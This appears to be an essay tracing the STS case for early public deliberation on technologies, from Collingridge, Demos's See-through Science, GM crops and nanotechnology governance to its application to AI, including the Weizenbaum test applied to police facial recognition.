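# The case from science and technology studies for early public deliberation on AI

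## Why engage the public before research directions are fixed

Upstream engagement is public deliberation on a technology's purposes, ownership and beneficiaries while its research directions can still change. The case for it comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. In the STS view, a technology has no single natural path. Funders, laboratories, firms and users choose one of several. In the early 2000s, several STS scholars in Britain and the United States concluded that the public should therefore join the discussion before the choice is settled. They developed the argument with genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology in mind, and some of them later applied it to AI.

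### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the STS scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

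Lock-in occurs when investments, institutions and habits make a technology's direction hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and one of his examples shows how it can build up without anyone intending it. To be safe, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, and building more large power stations looks safer than pursuing efficiency or a more decentralised system.

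Collingridge wanted decision-makers to favour technologies they could correct later, rather than count on better forecasting. That meant choosing many small units over a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low and several options open, and continuing scrutiny after adoption. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. They also complain that Collingridge, who wanted people whom planners usually leave out to take part in decisions, never explained how to identify these people in advance or how they could have any influence against far more powerful interests.

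Upstream engagement is one attempt to fill that gap. It also partly works around the missing knowledge. Even when a technology barely exists and nobody can list its harms, people can ask who is paying for it, who will own the results and what the funders hope to do with them.

### The argument of *See-through Science*

The best-known statement of the case is *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis from the London think tank Demos. Wilsdon was head of strategy at Demos, and Willis was associate director of the environmental group Green Alliance. The pamphlet begins with a short history in three phases.

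In 1985 Walter Bodmer wrote a report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, that made "public understanding of science" a professional duty of scientists. The campaign that followed relied on the deficit model, the assumption that public doubt about a technology comes from ignorance and that education will remove it. After rows over BSE ("mad cow disease"), GM crops, mobile phones and the MMR vaccine, a House of Lords committee detected "a new mood for dialogue" in 2000. Consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries multiplied. Wilsdon and Willis welcomed them but saw no clear link between what participants said and what scientists then chose to study. Their third phase, upstream engagement, was meant to create that link.

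Wilsdon and Willis wrote that people were trusting scientists less, but their own think tank, Demos, soon published contrary figures. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, cites a poll from its follow-up pamphlet in which 86 per cent of people in the UK thought science made a good contribution to society, up 5 per cent. The argument for early engagement can still be made without a crisis of trust, since someone may approve of science in general and still want a say over a particular branch of it.

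The case for early engagement rests mainly on a criticism of what public debate covers. Researchers at Lancaster University compared attitudes to GM and to information technology, and found that policy-makers tended to ask only what the risks were. Members of the public asked this too, but they also wanted to know what surprises might come, who would be responsible for dealing with them, and whether those people deserved trust. Wilsdon and Willis add questions about why this technology should be pursued rather than another, who needs it, who owns it, and who benefits. They think "Is it safe?" crowds these out. Asking it implies that experts can calculate the likelihood of each outcome, when often nobody knows what the outcomes are, and lets officials proceed as if everyone had already agreed on the purpose. Following the Lancaster sociologist Brian Wynne, they call this a new deficit model,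 in which experts misjudge what the public is worried about.

Wilsdon and Willis accept risk assessment and expect public involvement to improve it, but they object to stopping there. One of their examples is a 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation, which listed "brain-to-brain interaction" among the possible benefits of combining nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The foundation was about to control a budget of $5.7 billion for 2005. Wilsdon and Willis ask who had decided that this was a goal, and whom they had consulted.

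Early public debate was not a new idea, as they acknowledge. In 1994, nine years before the government's national debate on GM, the Science Museum and a British research council held a three-day conference on plant biotechnology in London. A panel of ordinary citizens cross-examined experts before an audience of more than 300. The conference had no mechanism for influencing policy, and little came of it. The Lancaster scholar Robin Grove-White told them it was an admirable initiative in "a political cul-de-sac". So on their own evidence, holding a debate early is not enough to influence policy.

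Advocates of early engagement want it to connect to actual research choices. Wilsdon and Willis wanted the research councils, which distribute public research money in Britain, to open their governing boards to people other than academics and industrialists. They also wanted outside scrutiny of how the councils frame research programmes, and asked the councils to consider setting aside part of their funds for engagement. They objected that the government was about to let a board made up mainly of senior business leaders allocate up to £178 million with little or no public involvement. Fourteen years later, Genus and Stirling still report the criticism that funders and firms often make the key commitments elsewhere and earlier than the engagement itself.

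### "GM Nation?" and the second chance

The main example in the pamphlet is "GM Nation?", a public debate on GM crops and food that the British government sponsored in 2003. One meeting, at the Great Yorkshire Showground in Harrogate, drew 250 people. The government's biotechnology advisers had asked for the debate, and ministers agreed to it without explaining what they would do with the findings. Nobody knew whether they would refuse to let farmers grow GM crops commercially if the public said no. The National Consumer Council described the debate as "consultation without inclusion". Independent evaluators from the University of East Anglia found that it had too little money, too few participants new to the subject and too little room for real deliberation.

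Wilsdon and Willis think the timing was probably a bigger flaw than any of these. By 2003 the biotechnology industry had made its commitments, and shoppers had first met the technology as products on supermarket shelves. Many participants said they were uneasy about the power of the multinational companies behind GM. At such a late stage, people with this concern about ownership and control could do little except oppose the crops, because they could no longer help steer the research towards different crops or different owners. Rogers-Hayden (2007) makes the general point in *Moving engagement upstream* that once commercial or other constraints have locked in a technology's applications, engagement may serve only token purposes, whether or not the organisers intend that.

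However, Joyce Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops*, points out that GM crops were the first technology of their kind that governments regulated on a precautionary basis from the earliest stages of development, in the 1980s. This early regulation did not prevent the controversy. Wilsdon and Willis could reply with their quotation from the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who says that by 1990 the regulators had turned open-ended worries about the environment into a matter for routine expert approval. If both accounts are right, governments attended to risk in good time but left a national discussion of purpose and control until 2003, and the claim that GM debate came "too late" applies only to that discussion.

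The pamphlet's evidence that an earlier discussion would have gone better is a comparison with human embryology, where public deliberation began in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and where policy-makers generally feel that the process worked. The pamphlet also expresses caution about the assumptions behind calling one case a success and the other a failure. The cases differ in much besides timing, since one concerned medicine and the other concerned food that large companies wanted to sell, so the comparison is only suggestive.

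Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, looked like an opportunity to try early public engagement. Demos and Green Alliance had argued in 2003 that much of it was at the stage biotechnology had reached in the late 1970s or early 1980s, with its eventual applications undetermined. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for a public debate before positions hardened, and the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, agreed. Wilsdon and Willis outlined a "Nano Nation?" debate meant to correct the faults of its predecessor. The government would explain at the outset how it meant to use the results. Participants would have time to form and revise their views, and their concerns would help set the agenda for research on social and environmental effects. Organisers would reconvene some of them as the field developed. Trials of roughly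 this kind followed.

Nanotechnology was one of several candidates for early public debate. The authors also name genomics, neuroscience, pervasive computing and artificial intelligence as areas where innovation was speeding up and raising ethical and social dilemmas. They mention AI only once and do not analyse it, at a time when few people would have disputed that it was early enough to debate the technology.

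### Private research

Research councils answer to the public, at least in principle, but companies do not. Wilsdon and Willis admit in their fourth chapter that this is a serious challenge to their argument. They cite interviews with managers at 12 innovation-based companies, which found little awareness of any need for public engagement and even less action. When these companies did talk to the public, they usually did so long after making the main business decisions, and several saw engagement as public relations. The profit motive, commercial confidentiality and patent law also discourage companies from engaging the public early.

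Yet the authors also argue that companies matter most. British firms spent almost twice as much on research as the public sector did, and conflicts of interest in corporate science were among people's concerns about GM. They therefore ask research-based companies to open their innovation processes at the earliest possible stage. They tell managers that outsiders bring useful ideas, as in open-source software, and that social responsibility belongs with research and product development rather than in the communications department, where it now sits. They also argue that well-designed regulation can stimulate innovation, citing Japanese makers of fuel-efficient cars.

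These proposals rely on persuasion. A company that prefers to keep its plans secret loses only some good ideas and perhaps some goodwill, and the authors do not say what should happen if it refuses. In a review on Soft Machines, Jones wrote that the pamphlet's most telling point was that industry was almost completely absent from the nanotechnology debate.

### Three reasons for asking early

Wilsdon and Willis distinguish three motives for public engagement, following Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at Sussex. The normative motive is that people in a democracy have a right to a say. The substantive motive is that engagement improves decisions, because participants bring knowledge and questions that experts lack. The instrumental motive is that engagement serves its organisers' interests, usually by building trust and preventing conflict.

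People with these different motives can support the same event and still disagree about whether it succeeded. Those who think the public has a right to be heard will ask whether people had a fair chance to speak and whether someone with power listened. Those who want better decisions will judge the event by the quality of the resulting decision. Those who want to avoid conflict can consider it a success if opposition dies down, even if nothing else changes.

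Wilsdon and Willis rely mainly on the substantive reason. They write that public engagement "must not just inform decisions – it must shape them". They also use the other reasons. They appeal to democratic principle through Jasanoff, tell scientists that early dialogue makes later clashes less likely, and remind companies what happened to Monsanto, the firm most closely associated with GM crops. Their evidence for the substantive claim is thin, because they give no detailed example of early public deliberation leading researchers to a better technology.

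Ministers favoured the instrumental reason. In its ten-year science strategy of July 2004, the government promised "upstream" debate so that public scepticism would not hold back technologies that were ready for use. Two years earlier, Tony Blair had told the Royal Society that academics in Bangalore said Europe had "gone soft on science" and India would overtake it. Wilsdon and Willis judged that "GM Nation?" had been partly normative, definitely instrumental and probably not substantive. Tom MacMillan's *Engaging in innovation* criticised the ten-year strategy on related grounds, arguing that policy-makers should treat engagement as an asset to innovation and not as damage limitation.

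The instrumental version was nonetheless the one that spread. *The challenge*, Corbyn's (2009) profile of Wilsdon for *Times Higher Education*, introduced upstream engagement as a way to avoid controversies like the row over GM food. This affects how governments treat the results, because a minister who wanted a launch without controversy would see a panel that concludes "we do not want this" as a failure, even though it may have done exactly what a substantive exercise is for.

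### Tait's criticism

Tait, a specialist in risk and regulation at the University of Edinburgh, criticized the idea on different grounds. Her article "Upstream engagement and the governance of science" appeared in *EMBO Reports* in 2009, and Tait (2010) summarized its argument in *The governance of science*.

Tait starts from the effects of organised opposition to GM crops. Campaigners had cast doubt on researchers' competence, brought about bans on field trials and seriously affected the advice governments received. In 2000 a court cleared 27 Greenpeace activists who had destroyed a GM crop because they believed it was right to do so. Tait sees in this period an intolerance of other views and a refusal to consider any use of the technology. She adds that journalists reported the activists uncritically and were hostile to more neutral or favourable findings. Many European governments refused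 to allow GM crops, although there was no evidence that approved ones had directly damaged health or the environment, and considerable evidence that they had benefits and that some farmers wanted them.

She therefore warns that if engagement can influence decisions about research without anyone weighing the evidence on risks and benefits, governments may soon have no solid basis for deciding about science. Their decisions will follow public opinion as it reacts to the latest event, with media campaigns strengthening or weakening the reaction. She proposes "rules for engagement" rather than an end to it. These rules would set standards for the quality and breadth of the evidence and encourage participants to listen to one another. She also asks when, if ever, the values and interests of one group should restrict the freedom of choice of others.

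Some of Tait's criticism does not apply to Wilsdon and Willis's pamphlet. They distinguish a snapshot of opinion from deliberation, in which people hear evidence and may change their minds. They leave final decisions to elected politicians, deny that public views should outrank expert ones, and say that campaign groups are often too quick to demand bans. They are not advising governments to follow each week's headlines. Tait does identify a gap on standards of evidence, though. Wilsdon and Willis praise citizens' juries because jurors can define the question, call witnesses and seek whatever information they think relevant, but they do not say what should happen if the jurors choose badly.

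Tait does not oppose discussing values. With Devos, Sanvido and one other colleague, she co-wrote *Towards a more open debate about values in decision-making on agricultural biotechnology*, which questions whether scientific uncertainty is what blocks GM cultivation in Europe. Wilsdon and Willis make a similar point about the language of risk. But Tait is much less hopeful about what discussion can do when some participants have no intention of compromising. In *Synthetic Biology*, a later talk abstract, she wrote that "'ethics' is not the problem and 'engagement' is not the answer."

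### The 2014 reassessment

Ten years after the pamphlet, Wilsdon returned to the subject in the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Public Understanding of Science*. In that introduction, *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) call engagement "necessary but insufficient" for opening up science and its governance, and concede that its advocates, themselves included, could fairly be accused of over-promising.

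Their explanation is that engagement had become "a procedural response to a more fundamental political challenge". Organisers had refined the design of mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. These groups looked "microscopic" compared with the scale of global science, and institutions could use them to gain trust for a policy they had already chosen. The three authors had seen engagement open up surprising discussions of the purposes of science, which institutions took seriously. They had also seen it close debates down, and had found themselves advising enthusiastic officials on when not to engage. Most innovation still happened in the private sector, while most engagement was still about universities and public bodies.

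Stilgoe and colleagues do not mention Tait, so they answer her only indirectly. They come closest on her fear that engagement would hand decisions to shifting opinion. If they are right about the first decade, the exercises that governments organised usually changed too little. That does not answer her GM example, because the protesters were never an invited panel. The two sides also differ on which kinds of public involvement to welcome. Stilgoe and colleagues want more room for "uninvited publics" who turn up outside the official process, and the activists who pulled up GM crops fit that description.

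They partly rebut her argument about evidence. Citing climate change, they observe that more scientific evidence does not win political battles. If that is right, rules about evidence would not have settled the GM dispute either. Such rules might still be useful, but they propose no rules of their own. They concede more on whether engagement is "the answer", since they once asked why to promote it and now ask when.

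They do not take up her question about freedom of choice. If anything, they make it harder to answer by quoting the criticism that these processes seem legitimate only to the people who take part in them. A farmer who wants to plant an approved GM seed, but whose government forbids it, was probably not on the panel and so may not see the ban as legitimate.

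## How technologies of humility and anticipatory governance work

An early public debate needs topics to discuss and a way for its conclusions to reach the laboratory. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard proposed a set of topics a year before *See-through Science* appeared. David Guston, a political scientist, spent more than a decade working on how to bring the public's conclusions into the laboratory, mainly in nanotechnology.

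### Jasanoff's four questions

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) gives the name "technologies of hubris" to the predictive methods that governments use to manage technology, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. She would keep these methods but finds three faults in them.

Predictive methods neglect the unknown. Analysts concentrate on what they can define, so clear short-term risks get more attention than vague long-term ones, and the analysts' technical skill gives the false impression that they have covered everything. These methods also pre-empt political debate. People who cannot phrase an objection in the terms of the analysis struggle to be heard, and experts decide out of public view what counts as objective. Lastly, those who use these methods rarely take account of challenges to their own assumptions. Toxicologists keep refining their tests on the false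 assumption that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After a gas leak at a US-designed factory in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its risk communication, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

Jasanoff proposes technologies of humility as a complement to prediction. These are "institutionalized habits of thought" for dealing with what is unknown, ambiguous or beyond control, and she groups them under framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

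An institution examines its framing by asking what the purpose is. A regulator who defines the problem as the safety of single chemicals will not learn how the chemicals act in combination. Someone convinced that violence is genetic may not look for social causes that people could change. Jasanoff notes that few governments have a systematic way to revisit how they first defined a problem.

Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Risk analysts already sort people into groups, such as children or the most heavily exposed, but mainly by physical and biological criteria. They leave out history, place and social ties, which may determine how well a person copes. Jasanoff wants the people at risk to take part in the analysis.

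Distribution concerns who benefits. Jasanoff argues that governments often bring in ethics committees at the end of the process to reassure the public, and that "ethics" does not cover all the economic changes a major technology brings. European policy-makers briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, an assessment of its social and economic impact, but dropped it.

Learning from a failed policy is difficult because even when everyone agrees that it failed, the people in charge may explain the failure differently from the people they excluded. Jasanoff argues that societies should compare these explanations instead of looking for a single cause.

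She offers these questions partly because she does not trust participation on its own. People may lack the knowledge or money to use formal procedures, or they may get involved only after the alternatives are gone. A consensus conference, in which lay citizens question experts and write joint recommendations, may have no lasting influence because it is a one-off event. Opening up the evidence can simply help opponents pick apart each other's positions. Like Wilsdon and Willis, she objects to limiting the discussion to risk. She raised her doubts about participation before most of the trials that led Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon to a similar view in 2014.

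She also says the reforms of her time left out the decisions companies make while designing and developing products. Her example is a technique that the seed company Delta and Pine Land patented in 1998. It would make crops produce sterile seed, so farmers could not replant what they harvested. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, the activist group RAFI named the technique "Terminator" and campaigned worldwide until Monsanto backed down, although the product was still years from the market. Jasanoff reads the campaign as a popular form of technology assessment that filled a gap in the official procedures. However, she has no plan for opening up corporate design decisions, and admits that her four headings have "untested force".

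### Real-time technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually for a legislature. The US Congress had an office for it from 1974 to 1995. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, criticize such offices for having little contact with the people developing the technology. The offices generally worked at politicians' request, advising them on how to respond to a technology. Real-time technology assessment is social research done alongside technical research so that its findings can influence the work in progress. It builds on a Dutch approach in which designers treat social effects as additional design criteria.

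The proposal has four components. The first, *analogical case studies*, compares the new technology with older ones. Researchers thinking about artificial cells, for instance, might study organ transplants or genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine than in farming. The second, *research programme mapping*, uses publication databases and interviews to find out who is working on what, so that assessors know which laboratories to approach.

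*Communication and early warning* tracks media coverage and public attitudes. Guston and Sarewitz imagine releasing engineered crystals into polluted air to capture contaminants. The public might well worry about breathing them in, and researchers would do better to learn this before committing to a product. In *technology assessment and choice*, assessors draw on all this work to write scenarios, which laboratory researchers and lay people then discuss together.

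In an idealised run, assessors write a scenario, S, of how a laboratory's work might affect society. Researchers and lay participants discuss it and develop altered versions, S′ and S″. The researchers talk these over with colleagues and may choose different questions or applications, while everyone records what happened in interviews, surveys or diaries. Later the assessors check whether the outcome looks more like S′ or S″ than like S. Guston and Sarewitz hypothesise that researchers who take part will change their priorities to increase the good effects and reduce the bad ones, and they call this hypothesis testable. The test is limited because S is only the assessors' guess at what would have happened otherwise, and the laboratory might have departed from it anyway.

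The two authors also foresee practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, and the public rarely takes an interest in a technology before it is on sale. They recommend starting with pilot projects.

They argue that none of this requires prediction. Nobody can say far in advance where a hurricane will strike, yet building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The US Federal Reserve changes interest rates in small steps, and research managers could likewise make modest decisions, monitor the results and adjust, which is close to what Collingridge wanted. They write that technological development is largely unpredictable and therefore not open to "anticipatory governance". Guston later gave "anticipation" another meaning and adopted the phrase as the name of his programme.

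### Foresight, engagement and integration at Arizona State

In 2003 Congress passed a nanotechnology act that called for research on the field's social dimensions, attention to social concerns in laboratory work, and regular public input. The National Science Foundation planned to fund one centre at about $13 million but then split the money. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 for its Center for Nanotechnology in Society, directed by Guston. The smaller grant led the centre to drop two of its four planned research themes, including "Equity and Political Economy", the one closest to Jasanoff's question about who benefits. The centre added a new theme on equity within five years. According to *David Guston*, a staff profile from the university's CSPO, the centre ran until 2016 on a total of about $13 million.

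*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston places it between going ahead regardless and imposing a ban, where the tools include licences, liability rules, standards, codes of conduct and the choices scientists make in the laboratory. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) grouped the programme under three capacities: foresight, engagement and integration.

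Foresight in anticipatory governance means practising for several possible futures. Guston traces "anticipate" to Latin words for taking hold of something beforehand, relates it to "capacity", and insists that it is not a synonym for "predict". Participants work through futures that are plausible given current science, and practise spotting problems and arguing about what to do. This practice can be useful even if none of the futures comes true. A group that had prepared for only one forecast would be badly placed if that forecast failed.

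Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. For example, the centre ran monthly science cafés in Phoenix for 40 to 50 people, as well as the national forum described below. In integration, social scientists work with scientists and engineers. In the centre's main integration project, ten doctoral students took part in twenty laboratory studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the scientists became more aware of the social side of their work and that some laboratory practices changed. He argues that the three capacities depend on one another, because the public needs scenarios to discuss and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public values.

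Guston's clearest example of the method concerns medical diagnosis. The centre worked with a laboratory that was building a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The centre applied its scenario methods to the unfinished device, and the laboratory's researchers took part in a workshop, a format the centre designed for people with various stakes in a technology. The researchers came away with strategic guidance and changed the focus of their research, but Guston does not say what they stopped or started doing.

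The centre also wrote a fictional scene about a similar device, "Doc in the Box", which tracks protein levels in a person's body and looks for changes that suggest early illness. Staff based such scenes on the scientific literature, asked nanotechnology researchers to remove technical errors, and then used the scenes to start public discussions.

Guston's conference slides, *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), list a "changed research agenda and strategy" as an outcome of foresight, and changed laboratory practice as an outcome of integration. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) likewise told its funder that contact with social scientists could lead nanotechnology researchers to "productive, reflexive decisions". The centre was describing its own work with willing partners. This is reasonable evidence that a workshop can influence a research programme,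 but much weaker evidence that the programme improved or that a reluctant laboratory would have responded the same way.

### The 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum

The centre's largest engagement exercise was a mini-public on human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to extend people's abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that 74 people took part in March 2008 at six university sites in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

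Each group met for a weekend, joined the other five for nine two-hour online sessions, some of them with experts, and then met for a second weekend to write its own report. Participants received $500 and a briefing of about sixty pages. The briefing included "Doc in the Box" and some less comforting scenes, such as a brain chip that loads information during sleep and a system that locates people from DNA in sewage. The organisers recruited through advertisements and tried to match the population, but only partly succeeded. Only 9 per cent of participants were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent nationally, and 31 per cent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent nationally.

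All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective and wanted more public information. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancement, and said stakeholders should have a say in research decisions. Five also asked for fair access.

Questionnaires before and after the forum recorded how views had moved:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly, out of six | 4.0 | 5.3 |
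| No opinion on risks versus benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Support for government research spending, 1 to 11 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The results depended on how the questions were worded. When the organisers asked how certain people were that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, the share at least somewhat certain fell from 82 to 66 per cent, although the table shows more people expecting a net benefit.

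Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, also reports how a small sample of the public viewed particular applications before and after a month of deliberation. Support for implants that detect disease early was 89 per cent both times. Wilsdon and Willis had asked whom the National Science Foundation consulted about "brain-to-brain interaction". Among Cobb's participants, support for implants that send information from one brain to another fell from 31 to 11 per cent, and opposition rose from 30 to 51 per cent. Only 13 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence that business would protect them from nanotechnology's risks, and deliberation did not change the figure.

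Cobb tested the common fear that group discussion just pushes people towards the majority view, and found little evidence that it does. He is cautious about his other findings. At most 73 of the 85 people who attended the first meeting answered both questionnaires, and there was no comparison group. Participants' gains in knowledge did not explain their changes of opinion, which does not fit easily with the view that opinions improve because people learn the facts. He concludes that this format is not obviously better than cheaper ones.

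Hamlett and colleagues urge government and industry to pay attention to the findings but name no research decision that changed as a result. Organisers had told recruits that the forum was meant to produce recommendations for policy-makers. Yet *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, acknowledges that the forum had no formal or direct link to policy-makers' decisions, though it might influence policy in other ways. Participants finished the month more confident that they could discuss such issues but less confident, seemingly with reason, that their opinions could affect political outcomes. The London conference on plant biotechnology had the same problem fourteen years earlier.

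### Nordmann's objection and Guston's reply

Some of the forum's scenes describe machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, had already objected to ethical debate of this kind in *If and Then* (2007). He describes speakers who begin by supposing that *if* some technology became possible, certain consequences would follow, and end by demanding that people deal with those consequences now, as if the technology were no longer in doubt. For example, if humans could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann finds people arguing as if this made anyone who doubts the research today complicit in murder, which does not follow.

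Nordmann thinks this does harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people who worry about immortality have less of it for the technologies already changing their lives. He criticizes James Wilsdon for describing enhancement technologies, in half a sentence, as moving from science fiction to the laboratory and on to the marketplace. Wilsdon and a co-editor had recommended upstream engagement on enhancement, but Nordmann argues that they should first have recommended finding out what new capabilities people might actually face.

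Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, later challenged anticipatory governance directly. He argues that people can prepare without picturing the future. Firefighters, for example, train for a plane hitting a nuclear plant because planes do crash in the world they know. But in a world transformed by new technology, he argues, people will have changed too, and it would be paternalistic to judge their technologies by present values. He adds that looking too far ahead can hide what is close by. Fracking, an old idea, surprised assessors who expected the latest science to determine the future of energy. Nordmann also sees hubris in the hope that assessors can find the right moment to intervene and so escape the dilemma of control. Jasanoff had also used the word "hubris" for the methods that her technologies of humility were meant to balance.

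Guston replied in a 2013 book chapter, which Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present "may well contribute to the perpetuation of present injustices". He opposed any prohibition on speculative thinking and saw imagining futures as an exercise of freedom. He made a more practical defence in his 2010 article. Governments were funding nanotechnology for its revolutionary potential, but the products on sale showed little of it. If the public may discuss only those products, it cannot examine the main reason for the spending.

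That seems a good answer to the complaint about scarce attention, at least where public money is already funding a vision. The two men also agree more than they seem to. Neither believes in prediction, and Nordmann is happy for people to imagine other worlds as long as they treat them as proposals to accept or refuse. The forum participants who rejected brain-to-brain implants were doing roughly that. His criticism applies to the way the centre wrote its scenes, some of which read like announcements for products already on the market, although the briefing labelled them as fiction. It applies less to the diagnostics workshop, where the researchers were still developing a device and could change what they did with it.

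### From anticipatory governance to responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is a later research-policy framework that combines anticipation, reflection, public inclusion and responsiveness. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, trace part of its origin to 2002, when Guston proposed that universities set up "centers for responsible innovation". He wanted to counterbalance the growing influence of commerce on campus. He also thought scientists owed society more than a contribution to the economy and decent treatment of research subjects. The term spread from the mid-2000s, helped by the US nanotechnology programme, whose official goals included "responsible development".

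In 2013 Stilgoe and several co-authors built on Guston's three capacities to produce a framework for entire research and innovation systems. Anticipatory governance had often relied on volunteers, mostly academic scientists and engineers, and the new framework was meant to connect such experiments in governance to surrounding institutions. Responsiveness, the willingness to change course, was the element the citizens' forum had most clearly lacked.

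Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version under the headings anticipate, reflect, engage and act. This was progress, since Wilsdon and Willis had been asking the research councils for something similar since 2004, though a council can adopt a framework without changing which projects it funds. Norwegian and Dutch funders set up their own programmes, and the European Commission made responsible innovation a theme across Horizon 2020, its largest research programme. Stilgoe and Guston attribute the Commission's interest partly to a wish to avoid more costly surprises like the public's rejection of GM crops, the same instrumental motive that had been behind earlier public engagement.

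Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) argues that anticipatory governance can help steer science and technology "toward humane ends", though it may not completely solve the problems of governing technology. The field grew quickly. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024) reviews just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which Guston helped found. It lists more than sixty related ideas and approaches, from anticipatory governance and real-time technology assessment to corporate social responsibility and sustainability, and welcomes the variety. This variety also allows an organisation to say it practises responsible innovation without asking who benefits.

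## How STS scholars extend the argument to AI

The STS scholars who developed the case for early engagement on GM crops and nanotechnology have been applying it to AI since at least 2015. They make four claims, some stronger than others: people should discuss what AI is for before they discuss its risks, experts should not set the agenda alone, earlier technologies offer usable lessons, and researchers should practise anticipation as part of their work on AI.

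All four depend on the view that technologies result from human choices, however transformative AI may prove, and that they help to structure society much as laws do. Guston repeated this view in an April 2026 talk in Phoenix, where he called for an urgent civic dialogue about AI, according to Arizona State University's *Guston's remarks on AI lead new salon format for Arizona Talks* (2026). Such a dialogue would have little to decide if the technology's path were inevitable.

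### Purposes before risks

Fifteen scholars from France, China, Spain, Britain and the United States signed *Acknowledging AI's dark side*, a letter to the journal *Science* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015). They included Guston, Sarewitz, Stilgoe, Stirling and Wilsdon, so leading advocates of early engagement had commented publicly on AI seven years before ChatGPT.

In 2023, also in *Science*, Stilgoe proposed a "Weizenbaum test" for AI, named after the computer scientist and AI critic Joseph Weizenbaum. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, while Stilgoe's test assesses a technology's public value by its effects in the world. A critical blog post, IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3*, lists the test's six questions. Those about benefits and costs overlap with Jasanoff's heading of distribution, and the one about reversibility goes back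 to Collingridge.

The table applies the six questions to one example, commercial facial recognition software in American policing. The facts come from *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology. The answers are neither theirs nor Stilgoe's, and other people might well answer differently.

| Question | Facial recognition in US policing |
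|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Police looking for suspects, and the companies that sell them the software |
| Who bears the costs? | People whom the software wrongly matches, including Black men whom police have wrongfully arrested |
| What will it mean for future generations? | They may take constant identification for granted; some schools already use it to monitor pupils |
| What will it mean for economies, security and our sense of being human? | Police may solve more crimes, but people may lose the chance to go unrecognised in public |
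| Is it reversible? | Partly. A police force can stop buying the software, but databases open to police already hold images of half of US adults |
| What limits should apply? | Options include independent testing, a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone, and a ban |

A regulator concerned only with risk would concentrate on errors, and the errors were serious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms and found false matches a hundred times more often for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Newer software may do better. But as Aidinoff and Kaiser report, some commentators think that training on a wider range of faces would put more people at risk, because software that recognises everyone equally well is a better tool for watching everyone. Fixing the errors would change one row of the table and leave most of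 the others as they are, which is a good argument for discussing the technology's purposes first.

IGC Publishing objects that six open-ended questions are not a test. A test needs reference answers, and different people applying it to the same system should get the same result. The objection is fair, because two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about a ban if one worries mostly about crime and the other mostly about the police. IGC Publishing accepts that the questions could serve as a framework for discussing policy. That is enough for upstream engagement, but somebody still has to hold the discussion and act on it.

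The questions also work best on a technology with one main use. "Who benefits?" is much harder to answer for a language model that people use for homework, medical advice and writing software. The University of Cambridge's *Beyond the Turing test* describes a related proposal by Jose Hernandez-Orallo and six colleagues to judge AI by its longer-term consequences for different people and communities, and that proposal would face the same difficulty.

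### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

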